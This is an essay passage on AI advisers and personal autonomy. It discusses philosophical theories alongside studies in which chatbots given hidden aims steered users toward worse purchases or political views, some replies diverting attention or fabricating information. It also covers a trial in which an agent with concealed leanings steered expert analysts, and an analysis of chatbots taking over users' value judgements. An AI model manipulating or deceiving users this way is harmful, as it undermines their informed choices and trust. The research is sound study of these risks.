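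Cases where nobody asked for the manipulation are harder to judge. Language models trained to maximise users' approval can learn to manipulate the most susceptible users, just as a recommender system can learn to shift people's tastes. The developers may have wanted only satisfied customers. Whether the model itself intends anything depends on what an intention is. Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and aims if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as though it had them, and by that standard some models probably qualify. Philosophers who think that intention requires consciousness, or a deeper kind of understanding, would need more evidence.

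One response is to define manipulation without requiring a real intention. Micah Carroll and three co-authors suggested in 2023 that a system is manipulative if it behaves as though it were pursuing an incentive to change people intentionally and covertly. Anne Barnhill's variant of Noggle's account defines manipulation by whether the influence makes a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the appropriate ideals. Either definition can apply to a trained model even if we don't know what goes on inside it. Klenk's idea of indifference also suits training, since a reward for approval is the same whether or not the user learned any reason for approving.

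A company that misleads people on purpose is more to blame than one that does so by accident, but intention may matter less for authenticity. On Mele's view, a brain tumour can destroy people's values as effectively as a brainwasher can. An adviser with no hidden aim may still shape a judgement that its user takes to be their own.

### Whether the participants' preferences were their own

Suppose a participant in Sabour and colleagues' experiment ended up preferring the fitness tracker with recurring fees. In Colburn's sense, the influence on her was covert only if the explanation of her preference could not still hold once she knew it, so the adviser's hidden aim isn't enough to make it covert. She could learn about the scoring scheme and still want the tracker if the adviser had pointed out a feature she really wanted, but not if she preferred the tracker only because she thought the adviser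 was on her side.

The researchers told everyone the truth after the experiment, including which options were best. If they had then collected a third set of ratings, they would have come close to running Colburn's test on 233 people. Participants who returned to the best option would have shown that the influence depended on their not knowing the truth. The fund experiment suggests that some might not have returned, though learning that a bank has an interest in the answer is less informative than learning that the chatbot has instructions to promote the worse fund.

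Bypassing is difficult to establish from the conversations. In those about purchases, about 30 per cent of the tactical adviser's replies tried to make the user feel good, 23 per cent diverted attention, 16 per cent offered justifications and 4 per cent contained fabricated information. Even a bad justification gives people something to assess. Diversion and fabrication lead people to judge from the wrong information, as slanted summaries would in Ana's case.

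Mele's account is also about values, and the participant's values may not have changed. She wanted a tracker that suited the user's needs and budget, and she still wanted one after the conversation, but she was wrong about which tracker that was. Most participants could presumably drop the new preference as soon as they heard the truth, so they weren't compelled to keep it. By Mele's standard their autonomy looks largely intact, which seems too lenient for a conversation that led so many of them to a bad choice. This may be because Mele designed his test for people like Beth, who would keep their new values however much accurate information they received.

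Christman's test is no easier to apply, because it concerns a person's basic values and commitments, and a preference for a fitness tracker is rarely one of these. Views about UBI are more likely to qualify. Someone who came to support UBI after a passing remark about job losses might learn about the hidden instructions and feel used, yet still think the remark was right. On Christman's theory, her support is her own if, on reflection, she isn't alienated from it, even if she resents how it came about.

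Enoch's theory applies more clearly to a commercial adviser than to the study. A customer who asks for advice is plausibly entitled not to be deceived about whose interests the adviser serves. If the deception shaped her preference, that preference is less than fully autonomous, like that of the young musician who gave up composing because someone lied about her talent. It is less clear that the researchers wronged the participants, who had agreed to take part in a study.

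Another difficulty is that, in both experiments, random assignment shows that a hidden prompt changed the average, but not whose preferences it changed. Even with the neutral adviser, 28 per cent of purchasing decisions moved to a worse option, so some people who switched under the score-driven adviser would probably have switched anyway. In the eight-week experiment, the average movement was about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which could mean that a few people changed their minds or that many shifted slightly. Applying a historical theory requires knowing what happened to a particular person, and these experiments can supply only a probability.

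### Rules against hidden influence

Legislators and AI companies have had to write rules without settling these disputes. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, whose prohibitions have applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The techniques must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

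The Act's ban combines several of the philosophers' tests. Its reference to consciousness resembles a covertness test, and its reference to informed decisions resembles a ban on bypassing. The comparison with what the person would otherwise have decided is a baseline. The words "or the effect" mean that nobody has to intend the distortion, and a recital to the Act adds that an intention to cause significant harm isn't necessary. But the word "purposefully" suggests that intent does matter, so it is uncertain how the ban applies to a model that learned to manipulate without anyone wanting it to.

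The ban requires significant harm, which makes it much narrower than any theory of autonomy. Promoting an unsuitable weight-loss medication might meet that requirement, but promoting an overpriced fitness tracker probably would not. The ban would be hard to apply to Ana's case, because she hasn't obviously suffered significant harm by no longer speaking at budget meetings, even if the assistant deceived her.

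A separate part of Article 5 bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but it doesn't mention personality or low self-esteem. The AI advisers in Sabour and colleagues' study had access to personality profiles, and participants with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a worse purchase.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, written by Askell, Carlsmith and other contributors, describes the character and conduct the company wants its models to have. It includes a disclosure test, which treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. It also says Claude should avoid techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. The disclosure test resembles Colburn's, but the influencer applies it instead of the person influenced, so it can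 be used during a conversation, before any harm is done. The scoring scheme would fail the test, since an adviser could hardly tell a user that it earned points for bad choices and expect the user to keep trusting it. The test is less useful against influence that the model doesn't detect in its own answers.

A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. The covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which Velez and colleagues chose partly because they were good at finding openings to raise UBI. The researchers told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, which may make the chatbot's covert instructions more defensible than a company's would be.

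OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a revision in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revision organises the document around five values, including honesty and human agency. OpenAI says the foundation of its approach is "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty covers being truthful about what the model does as well as what it knows, and supporting human agency means "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves".

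A hidden score would conflict with both values. The standard of agency is also stricter than a ban on manipulation, because an assistant could fall short of it without deceiving anyone. For example, accurate summaries that left Ana less and less able to follow the budget wouldn't strengthen her ability to choose for herself.

In an earlier version of the Spec, from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) committed to not allowing its models to be used for manipulation, for "undermining human autonomy, or eroding participation in civic processes". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the 2026 revision similar to what came before it, in both philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. Ana's would be a difficult case, because the Spec also says models should help people pursue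 what matters to them, and she now says the budget doesn't matter to her.

Under all of these rules, someone still has to find out whether an adviser has a hidden aim. Users are poorly placed to do this, since many of Sabour and colleagues' participants found the advisers helpful. Velez and colleagues propose that independent auditors ask a chatbot the same questions over time and check whether its answers become more slanted. An auditor could also check Ana's assistant by comparing its summaries with the minutes. The auditor would not need a theory of manipulation or access to anyone's intentions, but would learn only what the assistant had told Ana and would still have to ask her what she made of it.

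## Analysts who adopted an assistant's honest leaning

An honest assistant's summaries could be complete and its arguments for the automated system sound, even if it never argued for the other side. An auditor who compared Ana's summaries with the minutes would find no fault with it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested an adviser of this kind. In their randomised trial, which Anthropic published in October 2026, an AI agent argued truthfully for options that a competent analyst could defend. Coin flips determined which options it favoured, and the analysts who worked with it didn't know that.

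### Four choices and a recommendation

Fifty people with experience in causal inference, which uses data to estimate what effect something has had, acted as lead analysts for an invented farming cooperative. About 40 per cent of the cooperative's members had enrolled in its advisory service. The analysts had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend expanding it, ending it or running it as a trial for a year. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 per cent. The board hadn't said how to measure productivity, so the analysts had to decide that and three other questions of method.

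| Decision | The two options | Analysts who followed the agent's leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield for each unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Count every farm equally, or count bigger producers more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time in enrolled and other farms, or compare their levels and adjust for differences | 82% |
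| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the whole membership | 81% |

Another Chinese report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), gives these percentages and adds that each decision could move the estimate by several points. An analyst could therefore honestly find that the service met or missed the board's threshold, depending on how she made the four decisions.

The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For each analyst and each decision, a separate coin flip determined which option the agent's hidden instructions told it to favour. When the work reached that decision, the agent had to raise the option and make the strongest case for it that the data allowed. The instructions forbade it to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and let it change its position if the evidence clearly supported the other option.

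### How closely the choices followed the coins

The analysts' choices on the four analytical decisions matched the agent's leanings 86 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if the agent had had no influence. Herdağdelen and colleagues had registered four estimates as their main results. In the table, the p-value is the probability of finding an effect at least as large as the one observed if the agent's leaning made no difference.

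| Effect of the agent's leaning | Estimate, in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| On which option analysts chose in the four analytical decisions | +72 | below 0.001 |
| On the final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| On recommending a policy that didn't fit the analyst's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| On abandoning a side the analyst had already taken | +53 | below 0.001 |

The first estimate is a difference of 72 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 83. Analysts chose an option about 86 per cent of the time when the agent favoured it and 14 per cent when it favoured the alternative. Assuming no analysts deliberately went against the agent, about 72 per cent of the choices would have been different if the coin had landed the other way. The other 28 per cent would have been the same either way, and half of those matched the agent's leaning by chance.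 So when an analyst's choice matched the agent's leaning, there is roughly a five-in-six chance (72 out of 86) that the analyst would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. By the same reasoning, the score-driven shopping adviser caused only a little over half of the switches to a worse purchase.

The coin for the final recommendation had less effect, and possibly none. When the agent favoured expanding the service, 54 per cent of analysts recommended expanding it, compared with 36 per cent when the agent favoured ending it. With only fifty people, the trial could easily have missed a real effect of this size. The analysts also had less left to decide by then, because their estimates already stood above or below the board's threshold. In an unplanned analysis, the leanings on the four earlier decisions predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations, whereas always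 guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. So the agent's influence on the method probably carried through to the conclusion, although someone should repeat the analysis with more people.

In 38 cases, an analyst had stated a preference before the agent gave its own. These analysts changed sides 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed with them, and 6 per cent of the time when it agreed. One had spent over forty minutes reading the material and writing a plan. When the agent argued for changing two of the plan's decisions, the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

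Such cases were a minority of the 200 decisions. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent named its side first in 77 per cent of them. It compares this to anchoring, in which the first number or proposal in a discussion pulls later judgements towards it. Every agent in the trial had a leaning, so the results can't fully separate the effect of its arguments from the effect of speaking first.

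The trial has other limits. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. They used a single task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Almost a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, though experience, education and trust in AI didn't reliably change how much the agent influenced people. The researchers also told the agent to take sides, and an ordinary agent might argue less firmly. But ordinary agents have leanings too: when the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs.

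### The analysts' own explanations

Afterwards the analysts explained why they had chosen each option over the other, without being able to reread their conversations. In their explanations, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. When rating whose recommendation it was, 52 per cent considered it more their own than the agent's, including 35 per cent who considered it mostly or entirely their own. They also rated their confidence from 0 (no better than a coin toss) to 100 (a conclusion they would stake their professional reputation on). Those who had followed the agent on all four decisions averaged 71, and the others 73.

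新智元 presents these answers as a case of falsified memory, but the analysts remembered most of their decisions correctly. The 15 per cent is also weaker evidence of self-deception than it seems. The analysts may have given their reasons because the questions asked for reasons. A doctor asked why she chose one drug over another will usually describe the drugs, not mention the colleague who told her about them.

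Estate agents in an older experiment were more clearly mistaken about what had influenced them than the analysts, most of whom only left out the true explanation. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes how researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with altered prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, yet the altered prices swayed them as much as they swayed the students. The students admitted that the listed price had influenced them, but the agents mostly denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their own professional judgement.

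A preference can still be a person's own even if they explain it wrongly. But people who misunderstand what shaped their choice can't correct for it, and their feeling that the choice was their own is poor evidence of where it came from. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The 52 per cent therefore shows how the recommendation felt to the analysts, which matters a great deal on some theories of autonomy and very little on others.

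### Arguments that engaged the analysts' judgement

Many of the analysts probably passed Frankfurt's test of endorsement. They were fairly confident in their conclusions and could defend them, and on his theory it doesn't matter that a coin had selected the arguments they heard. But a rating of ownership doesn't show that someone endorses the preference behind a choice. The analyst who gave up the forty-minute plan may have been convinced, or may have been tired of the subject. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether their participants were persuaded or just went along. Someone who went along might still wholeheartedly endorse relying on the agent for such details. Her decision to defer would then be her own, even if she had no opinion about how to weight the farms.

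Mele's ban on bypassing doesn't clearly exclude any of this. The agent gave reasons that the analysts could understand and check against the data, much as the dean did when he tried to persuade Beth. It seldom explained why a competent person might choose the other option, and in 39 per cent of decisions the analysts neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. But they could have asked, and they had the training to work out the opposing case themselves. Ana is in a weaker position when her assistant argues for only one side, because she wasn't at the meeting and may not know the case for the other.

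Nearly all the analysts' choices count as autonomous if autonomy requires only the opportunity to assess one's reasons, but many may not if it requires actually comparing the alternatives. The stricter requirement would also exclude many ordinary professional choices, since few analysts reconsider every default in their software.

### Learning about the coin

Suppose an analyst counted every farm equally because the agent pointed out that the cooperative exists to serve all its members, and she then learns about the coin. Her reason is as good as it was before, but she now knows that the agent would have argued just as hard for counting bigger producers more, perhaps on the grounds that they grow most of the food. If she considers that argument and still prefers equal weights, she keeps her preference while knowing what explains it, so by Colburn's test the influence wasn't covert.

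Another analyst might have chosen equal weights because the agent recommended them and she thought it knew best. Learning about the coin removes her only reason, because the recommendation was no evidence that equal weights were better. By Colburn's test, her preference probably did depend on covert influence. The two analysts could have made the same choice after the same conversation and given the same answers on the questionnaire.

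Christman's test is whether the analysts would be alienated from their choices once they knew this history. The trial's four registered estimates can't show this, because they describe choices people made without knowing about the coin. Looking at the most suspicious participants wouldn't help either. Six guessed that the study was about AI's influence on human decisions, but none guessed that chance had set the agent's preferences (Wright, 2026, *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*).

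An analyst might not mind about the farms but still be upset about herself. She never had strong feelings about weighting and can change it in a minute, but she thought of herself as someone who reached her own conclusions. On Christman's theory, the relevant commitment is to independent judgement. The discovery hurts because she still holds that commitment. She might disown the report, but that would be a sign that her professional values were her own.

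### Teachers, colleagues and other accidents

People have always taken views from the teachers and colleagues they happened to meet. The philosopher G. A. Cohen gives a well-known example in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). As a young man, he chose to study at Oxford over Harvard. Philosophers trained at Oxford in those years mostly accepted a sharp distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and those that are true because of how the world is, while philosophers trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen accepted the distinction and could argue for it, but he thought he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. This disturbed him, yet few people would say that the opinion was not his own.

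Analysts who work without AI are also subject to such accidents. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, note that independent teams regularly reach conflicting conclusions when they test the same hypothesis on the same data. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes a reanalysis of one such study, on whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The researchers' prior beliefs about the question turned out to be a major reason the teams' estimates differed. So if the cooperative's analysts had worked alone, their training and politics might have determined what the coin determined in the trial.

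This comparison shows that a choice doesn't become someone else's just because it depends on an arbitrary cause. An analyst who found two methods equally good could toss a coin, and the choice would still be autonomous. But she would know that she had tossed it, so she could tell the board that she had no reason to prefer either method and report the estimate from each. Similarly, before Turner puts his name to an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices suit the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. An analyst who meets this standard has a good claim to call her recommendation her own, wherever she first heard the arguments for it.

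A colleague who recommends a method has usually tried it and seen it fail a few times, so the recommendation is some evidence in the method's favour. The recommendation of the agent in the trial was no evidence, because its leaning had been assigned. An agent without an assigned leaning is closer to the colleague, since its preferences come from its training and may reflect what many good analysts do. The trial therefore doesn't show that an ordinary agent's advice is arbitrary.

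On Christman's theory, a view is also more securely a person's own if it survives repeated reflection over time. Cohen kept his opinion through decades among philosophers who disagreed with him, and he knew exactly where it had come from. The analysts had about an hour with one adviser, and nobody in the conversation to argue the other side.

### One adviser for very many people

Because the trial flipped a separate coin for each analyst, the agent's influence would have been almost invisible to anyone who looked only at the totals. Suppose a hundred analysts each make one of these decisions with an agent whose leaning is set by its own coin flip. About fifty will choose each option, as they might have without any influence. If a single flip sets the leaning of all hundred agents, and the analysts follow it as often as the participants did, about 86 will choose the same option. Each analyst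 depends on her agent to the same extent in both cases, but in the second a reader will see broad agreement among experts. Ordinary agents, which chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs, are closer to the second case.

In a passage that Wright quotes, Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that apparent consensus "may then reflect the model's priors rather than independent judgment". Presenting a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, Anthropic raises a similar concern that AI's distinctive analytical choices could affect people's collective understanding of their economy and society.

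The evidence on whether AI makes research more uniform is mixed, and uniformity isn't always bad. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* reports that telling AI agents about a researcher's opposition to immigration didn't detectably change the agents' estimates. Such agents could remove some political bias from research, along with the variety that came from researchers' different politics. But Bertran and colleagues found that AI analysts working alone can reproduce much of the diversity seen among human teams.

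On most procedural theories, none of this changes whether a particular analyst is autonomous, because her reasons, her history and her ability to reflect are the same whether she is the only person with that agent or one of a million. The harm falls on people who treat the experts' agreement as independent confirmation. But the numbers could affect her own autonomy indirectly. Westlund's dialogical reflection requires a readiness to answer criticism, and an analyst whose colleagues have all absorbed the same argument is less likely to meet any. She might also mistake their agreement for independent support. And on Christman's theory, she might accept her choice if she thinks it came from one helpful conversation, but reject it after learning that nearly everyone with the same agent made the same choice.

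### Deferring for an hour

Some of the analysts' choices involved values. For example, whether a small farm should count as much as a large one depends partly on whose interests the cooperative serves. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) acknowledges that such decisions often depend on the experience and values of whoever makes them. But an analyst who accepted the agent's weighting for one report didn't necessarily change her values. She may have had no view of her own, used the agent's for that report, and dropped it afterward. To find a lasting change, researchers would have to give her a similar decision some weeks later, without the agent, and see whether she made the same choice. Mele's account concerns values that a person can't shed, and nothing in the trial suggests that the analysts couldn't shed theirs.

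Deferring may also have been sensible. Of the eleven analysts who chose to work without AI, six made serious errors of method or coding, compared with three of the fifty who used the agent. The eleven also took a median of 90 minutes, against 65 for those with the agent. They are a weak comparison group because they were few and self-selected, but the gap gives an analyst some reason to trust the agent's code. She may then extend that trust to the question of whose farms should count, where skill at coding gives the agent no special authority.

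Expertise may protect people better when there are mistakes to find. In a study by Ma and colleagues (2026), *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, 20 professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task down and scrutinised the agent's output. Such scrutiny would have helped less in the cooperative's case, because both options were defensible and the agent's arguments contained no errors.

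The trial is therefore only indirect evidence about people who accept a loss of influence. The analyst who wrote "let use you recomendation" knew that someone else's judgement was replacing the plan, and accepted it. Analysts who thought of the recommendation as their own didn't know they had less say, so they hadn't accepted it. Ana knows that she has stopped speaking at the meetings, but she could still resemble those analysts if she believes that stopping was entirely her own idea.

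## Chatbot users who hand over value judgements

Most of the analysts in the farming trial didn't notice how far their agent was leading them, but some chatbot users hand over their judgement openly. They ask whether they are in the wrong, whether to leave a partner or whether they are good people, and they accept the answer. For *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues looked for such exchanges in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The conversations were ordinary ones, and no researcher had given Claude a hidden aim.

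### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

The researchers consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might distort this person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is scrubland. It might distort their value judgement by pressing them, without their noticing, into ranking economic needs above the environment. Or only their action might be distorted, if they know the facts and care about the forest but are short of time and submit a public comment drafted by the assistant that misstates their position.

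Losing a skill doesn't by itself count as disempowerment, as when someone who has GPS forgets how to navigate by the stars. Deferring to someone doesn't count either, unless it leads to one of the three distortions.

A user's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about their own health, and so could disempower the patient, although a good doctor doesn't. The potential is actualised when a user adopts a false belief, or judges or acts against their own values.

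The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small AI model discarded those that had no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, or in which the user wanted to do harm. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. For value judgements, a conversation was rated moderate if the user regularly let the chatbot decide what is right, and severe if the user systematically handed over moral judgement. In conversations rated moderate or severe, the model also checked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

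| Kind of distortion | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 per cent of them would be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential also varied by subject. It appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 per cent of those about society and culture, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

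The figures are approximate. When the researchers compared the larger model's ratings with human ratings, more than 95 per cent were within one level. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every mild case as moderate would also meet it.

Where value judgements were at risk, the chatbot most often judged someone's character, for example by calling a user's partner toxic or narcissistic. The second most common pattern was that it told the user what to do. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and seldom disputed them.

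### Approval and regret

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Exchanges with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The researchers suggest that this may show a weakness in training chatbots on short-term approval, or that it may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". A user with that desire might resemble Frankfurt's willing addict, who is glad to be moved by his craving.

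Ratings were more mixed when the distortion seemed to have actually happened. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, and most of those in the December sample continued to believe them. Ratings were much lower when users had acted or judged against their own values. However, the model identified these cases partly from expressions of regret, and people who regret following a chatbot's advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs up. The low ratings therefore don't show that people usually notice when a chatbot has overridden their values.

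Regret often followed when users sent a message written by the chatbot to a romantic interest, relative or former partner. To protect privacy, the researchers published summaries with illustrative phrases instead of real quotations. In the summaries, users say things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". This resembles alienation in Christman's sense, except that the users disown something they did, and their values may not have changed.

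The share of rated exchanges with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Users also talked more about personal subjects, but this doesn't fully explain the rise because the rate went up within those subjects too. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about the time of the sharp increase. But the share kept rising for months, and the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed, so the researchers don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

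They also tested a preference model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training by how much people are likely to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose among them. The chosen answer was about as likely to be disempowering when the model had more answers to choose from. This preference model didn't favour disempowerment as strongly as users' ratings did, but it did little to discourage it.

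### What one conversation leaves out

Historical theories of autonomy need facts that these transcripts don't contain. The researchers analysed each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell what a user had valued a month earlier or would have come to value without the chatbot. A woman who asks whether her husband is selfish may want an opinion to adopt, or may have made up her mind years ago and want agreement. Christman's test depends on how she would react to learning where her view came from, and Mele's on whether she could give it up, but she may never tell the chatbot either of these things.

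Slow influence is especially easy to miss. Each of Ana's thirty-six monthly conversations might be rated none or mild, because she asks for a summary, the assistant adds a recommendation, and she remains free to disagree. The researchers warn that repeated disempowerment can compound, much as people can lose themselves in a relationship over decades, but a method that rates one conversation at a time can't add up the effects. Ana is also content, so she would show no regret for the model to detect.

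The researchers accept that finding no distorted value judgements in the December sample doesn't mean there were none. This result is very weak evidence of how many people's values had changed.

### Clarifying values and adopting them

The rating scale distinguishes between helping people clarify their values and giving them values to adopt. On this scale, a conversation has no potential to distort value judgements if the chatbot "helps user clarify their own values" and offers several perspectives. It has that potential when users leave the judgement to the chatbot, because the chatbot's values may then replace theirs.

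This line depends on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's idea of values as deep principles that guide a person across many situations, unlike passing preferences. The researchers also believe that each person must discover their own values, and cite the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who tried to restore his clients' ability to sense what mattered to them. On this view, a chatbot that substitutes its own judgement for the user's risks disempowering them, even when it aims to help and its values are good.

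The theory of autonomy behind this is procedural, because it sets no limit on what people may value. In the forest example, pressure in favour of the environment would be just as bad as pressure against it. The theory is also largely structural, because it compares a person's judgement with the deeper values they already have, much as Watson compares what moves people with what they would defend in a cool moment. It is partly historical too, since unconscious pressure makes the resident's judgement inauthentic. But the researchers apply this historical condition only to the judgement and don't ask how the resident acquired the deeper values.

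If a chatbot helped the deferential wife clarify her values, she would probably find that she wants above all to serve her husband, and the conversation would count as harmless. If Ana asked a different assistant to help her work out what she cares about, it might help her discover that she loves free evenings and expert administration, and so make her more confident in a preference that the first assistant had produced. Friedman's objection that Frankfurt's theory assumes an uncaused "true self" also applies here.

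The line may also be too strict about new values. Suppose a man who has never thought about farm animals asks a chatbot whether their suffering matters. It says that it does and gives reasons. He argues with it, reads further, and a month later stops eating meat. He got the value from the chatbot rather than discovering it in himself, but he assessed it at every stage. Mele's theory can count the value as his own because the chatbot engaged his judgement, and Christman's would do so if he is still comfortable with the value after reflecting on how he came to hold it. The researchers might agree, since their definition of actual disempowerment concerns the outcome. But the scale describes the ideal conversation as one in which the chatbot doesn't impose a judgement, and a rater might mark this conversation down because the chatbot gave him an answer.

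### Autonomy within a field of work

Values can also shift when nobody asks for moral advice. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) study domain-specific autonomy, the capacity to govern one's own actions within a particular field of skill. A doctor might lose some of this autonomy in diagnosing patients but keep her autonomy in the rest of her life. They argue that AI decision-support systems can weaken the competence and authenticity that domain-specific autonomy requires.

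Competence suffers partly because AI systems give few signs when they are wrong. A radiologist can see that a patient has moved during a scan and know that the image will be unreliable, but an AI system's mistaken diagnosis may look just like its correct ones. People can also lose skills, or fail to acquire them. In one experiment, students gave better feedback on each other's work while an AI tool prompted them, but when the researchers removed the tool, their comments became shorter and more generic. Buijsman and colleagues accept some of these losses, since a programmer who depends on an AI assistant may write better programs with it than they ever did alone. Buijsman and colleagues are more concerned about people losing control over their values.

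On their view, a change in someone's values is authentic only if the person could, at least in principle, become aware of it. Otherwise the person can't judge whether the change fits their practical identity, the central commitments that shape how they see the world and decide what to do. This resembles Colburn's account of covert influence, except that Colburn is concerned with whether people could know why they have a preference, rather than whether they could know that their values have changed.

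Vicente and Matute gave people a biased AI system to help them classify medical images. The participants made errors that matched the system's bias, and after it was removed they still made more errors than people who had never used it. Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards the model's side, and so did their answers to a later survey. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when the model agreed with them, compared with 30 per cent when it disagreed.

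These experiments show that an AI system's influence can outlast its use and that people often don't notice it, but they don't show that values changed. A person who misreads medical images has picked up a bad habit of judgement and may still care about patients just as much. An opinion about social media is closer to a value, though perhaps a shallow one. *Who's in Charge?* cites the writing experiment as an example of distorted action, because the posts expressed views that weren't the writers' own. The experiment that found shifts in moral judgement lasting 14 days is more direct evidence of a change in values.

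Failing to notice an influence is also different from being unable to notice it. If the researchers had told the writers that the model was biased, most of the writers could presumably have looked back at their posts and seen its effect. Their new opinions might therefore be authentic under the condition that Buijsman and colleagues set. Requiring people to actually notice each change would rule out those opinions, but also many ordinary changes. For example, someone who moves to a new city may realise only years later that they now care less about money and more about their neighbours.

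Buijsman and colleagues "postulate" that small shifts accumulate over a long period. Vicente and Matute, for example, tested people on only one set of images after removing the biased system, so their study can't show whether shifts accumulate in this way.

### Whether an unnoticed shift needs a manipulator

In *Inauthentic Value Shifts: More than Manipulation*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026) respond to two objections that Aboodi raised in a 2025 commentary. One is that inauthentic value shifts may be a problem when manipulation causes them, but are not a problem in their own right. Buijsman and colleagues reply that alienation from one's identity is itself a problem, and that designers of AI systems need to take it into account.

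Their earlier paper had invited the objection by describing long-term erosion of people's values as an especially worrying type of manipulation. It gave a good reason for the worry, which is that people can often recover a lost skill by working without the AI system, whereas a changed value is harder to detect and repair. Someone who tries to recover their old values must do so while partly holding the new ones. But this shows only that such changes can be serious, and Aboodi could agree and still blame the manipulation.

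How far the two sides disagree depends on what counts as manipulation. Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that nobody can identify a manipulative intention or attitude in many cases where algorithms select what people see. If Aboodi thinks manipulation requires such an intention or attitude, much of AI's influence on values falls outside his concern. If he accepts Klenk's indifference view, which *Rethinking Manipulation* describes, a company that trains a system to maximise clicks could easily count as a manipulator, and he could condemn most of what Buijsman and colleagues condemn.

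The main disagreement is over honest systems. Suppose a cancer ward uses software that ranks treatments by how long patients are likely to live, because that is the outcome with the best data. Its designers explain this and want doctors to think for themselves. After two years, a doctor who used to put patients' comfort first gives more weight to survival, and hasn't noticed the change. Reasonable doctors hold both views, so she hasn't made a mistake, and no one has manipulated her by any of the usual definitions.

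Aboodi can point out that two years of working beside a surgeon might have changed her in the same way, and that few people would call the result inauthentic. To answer this, Buijsman and colleagues need to show that something is wrong with the doctor's new priorities besides any harm to her patients. The best evidence would be her own reaction to a list of her decisions from before and after the change. If the list appalled her, it would be reasonable to say that the new priorities had never really been hers. If she thought about it and decided that she had become a better doctor, it would be hard to see what she had lost.

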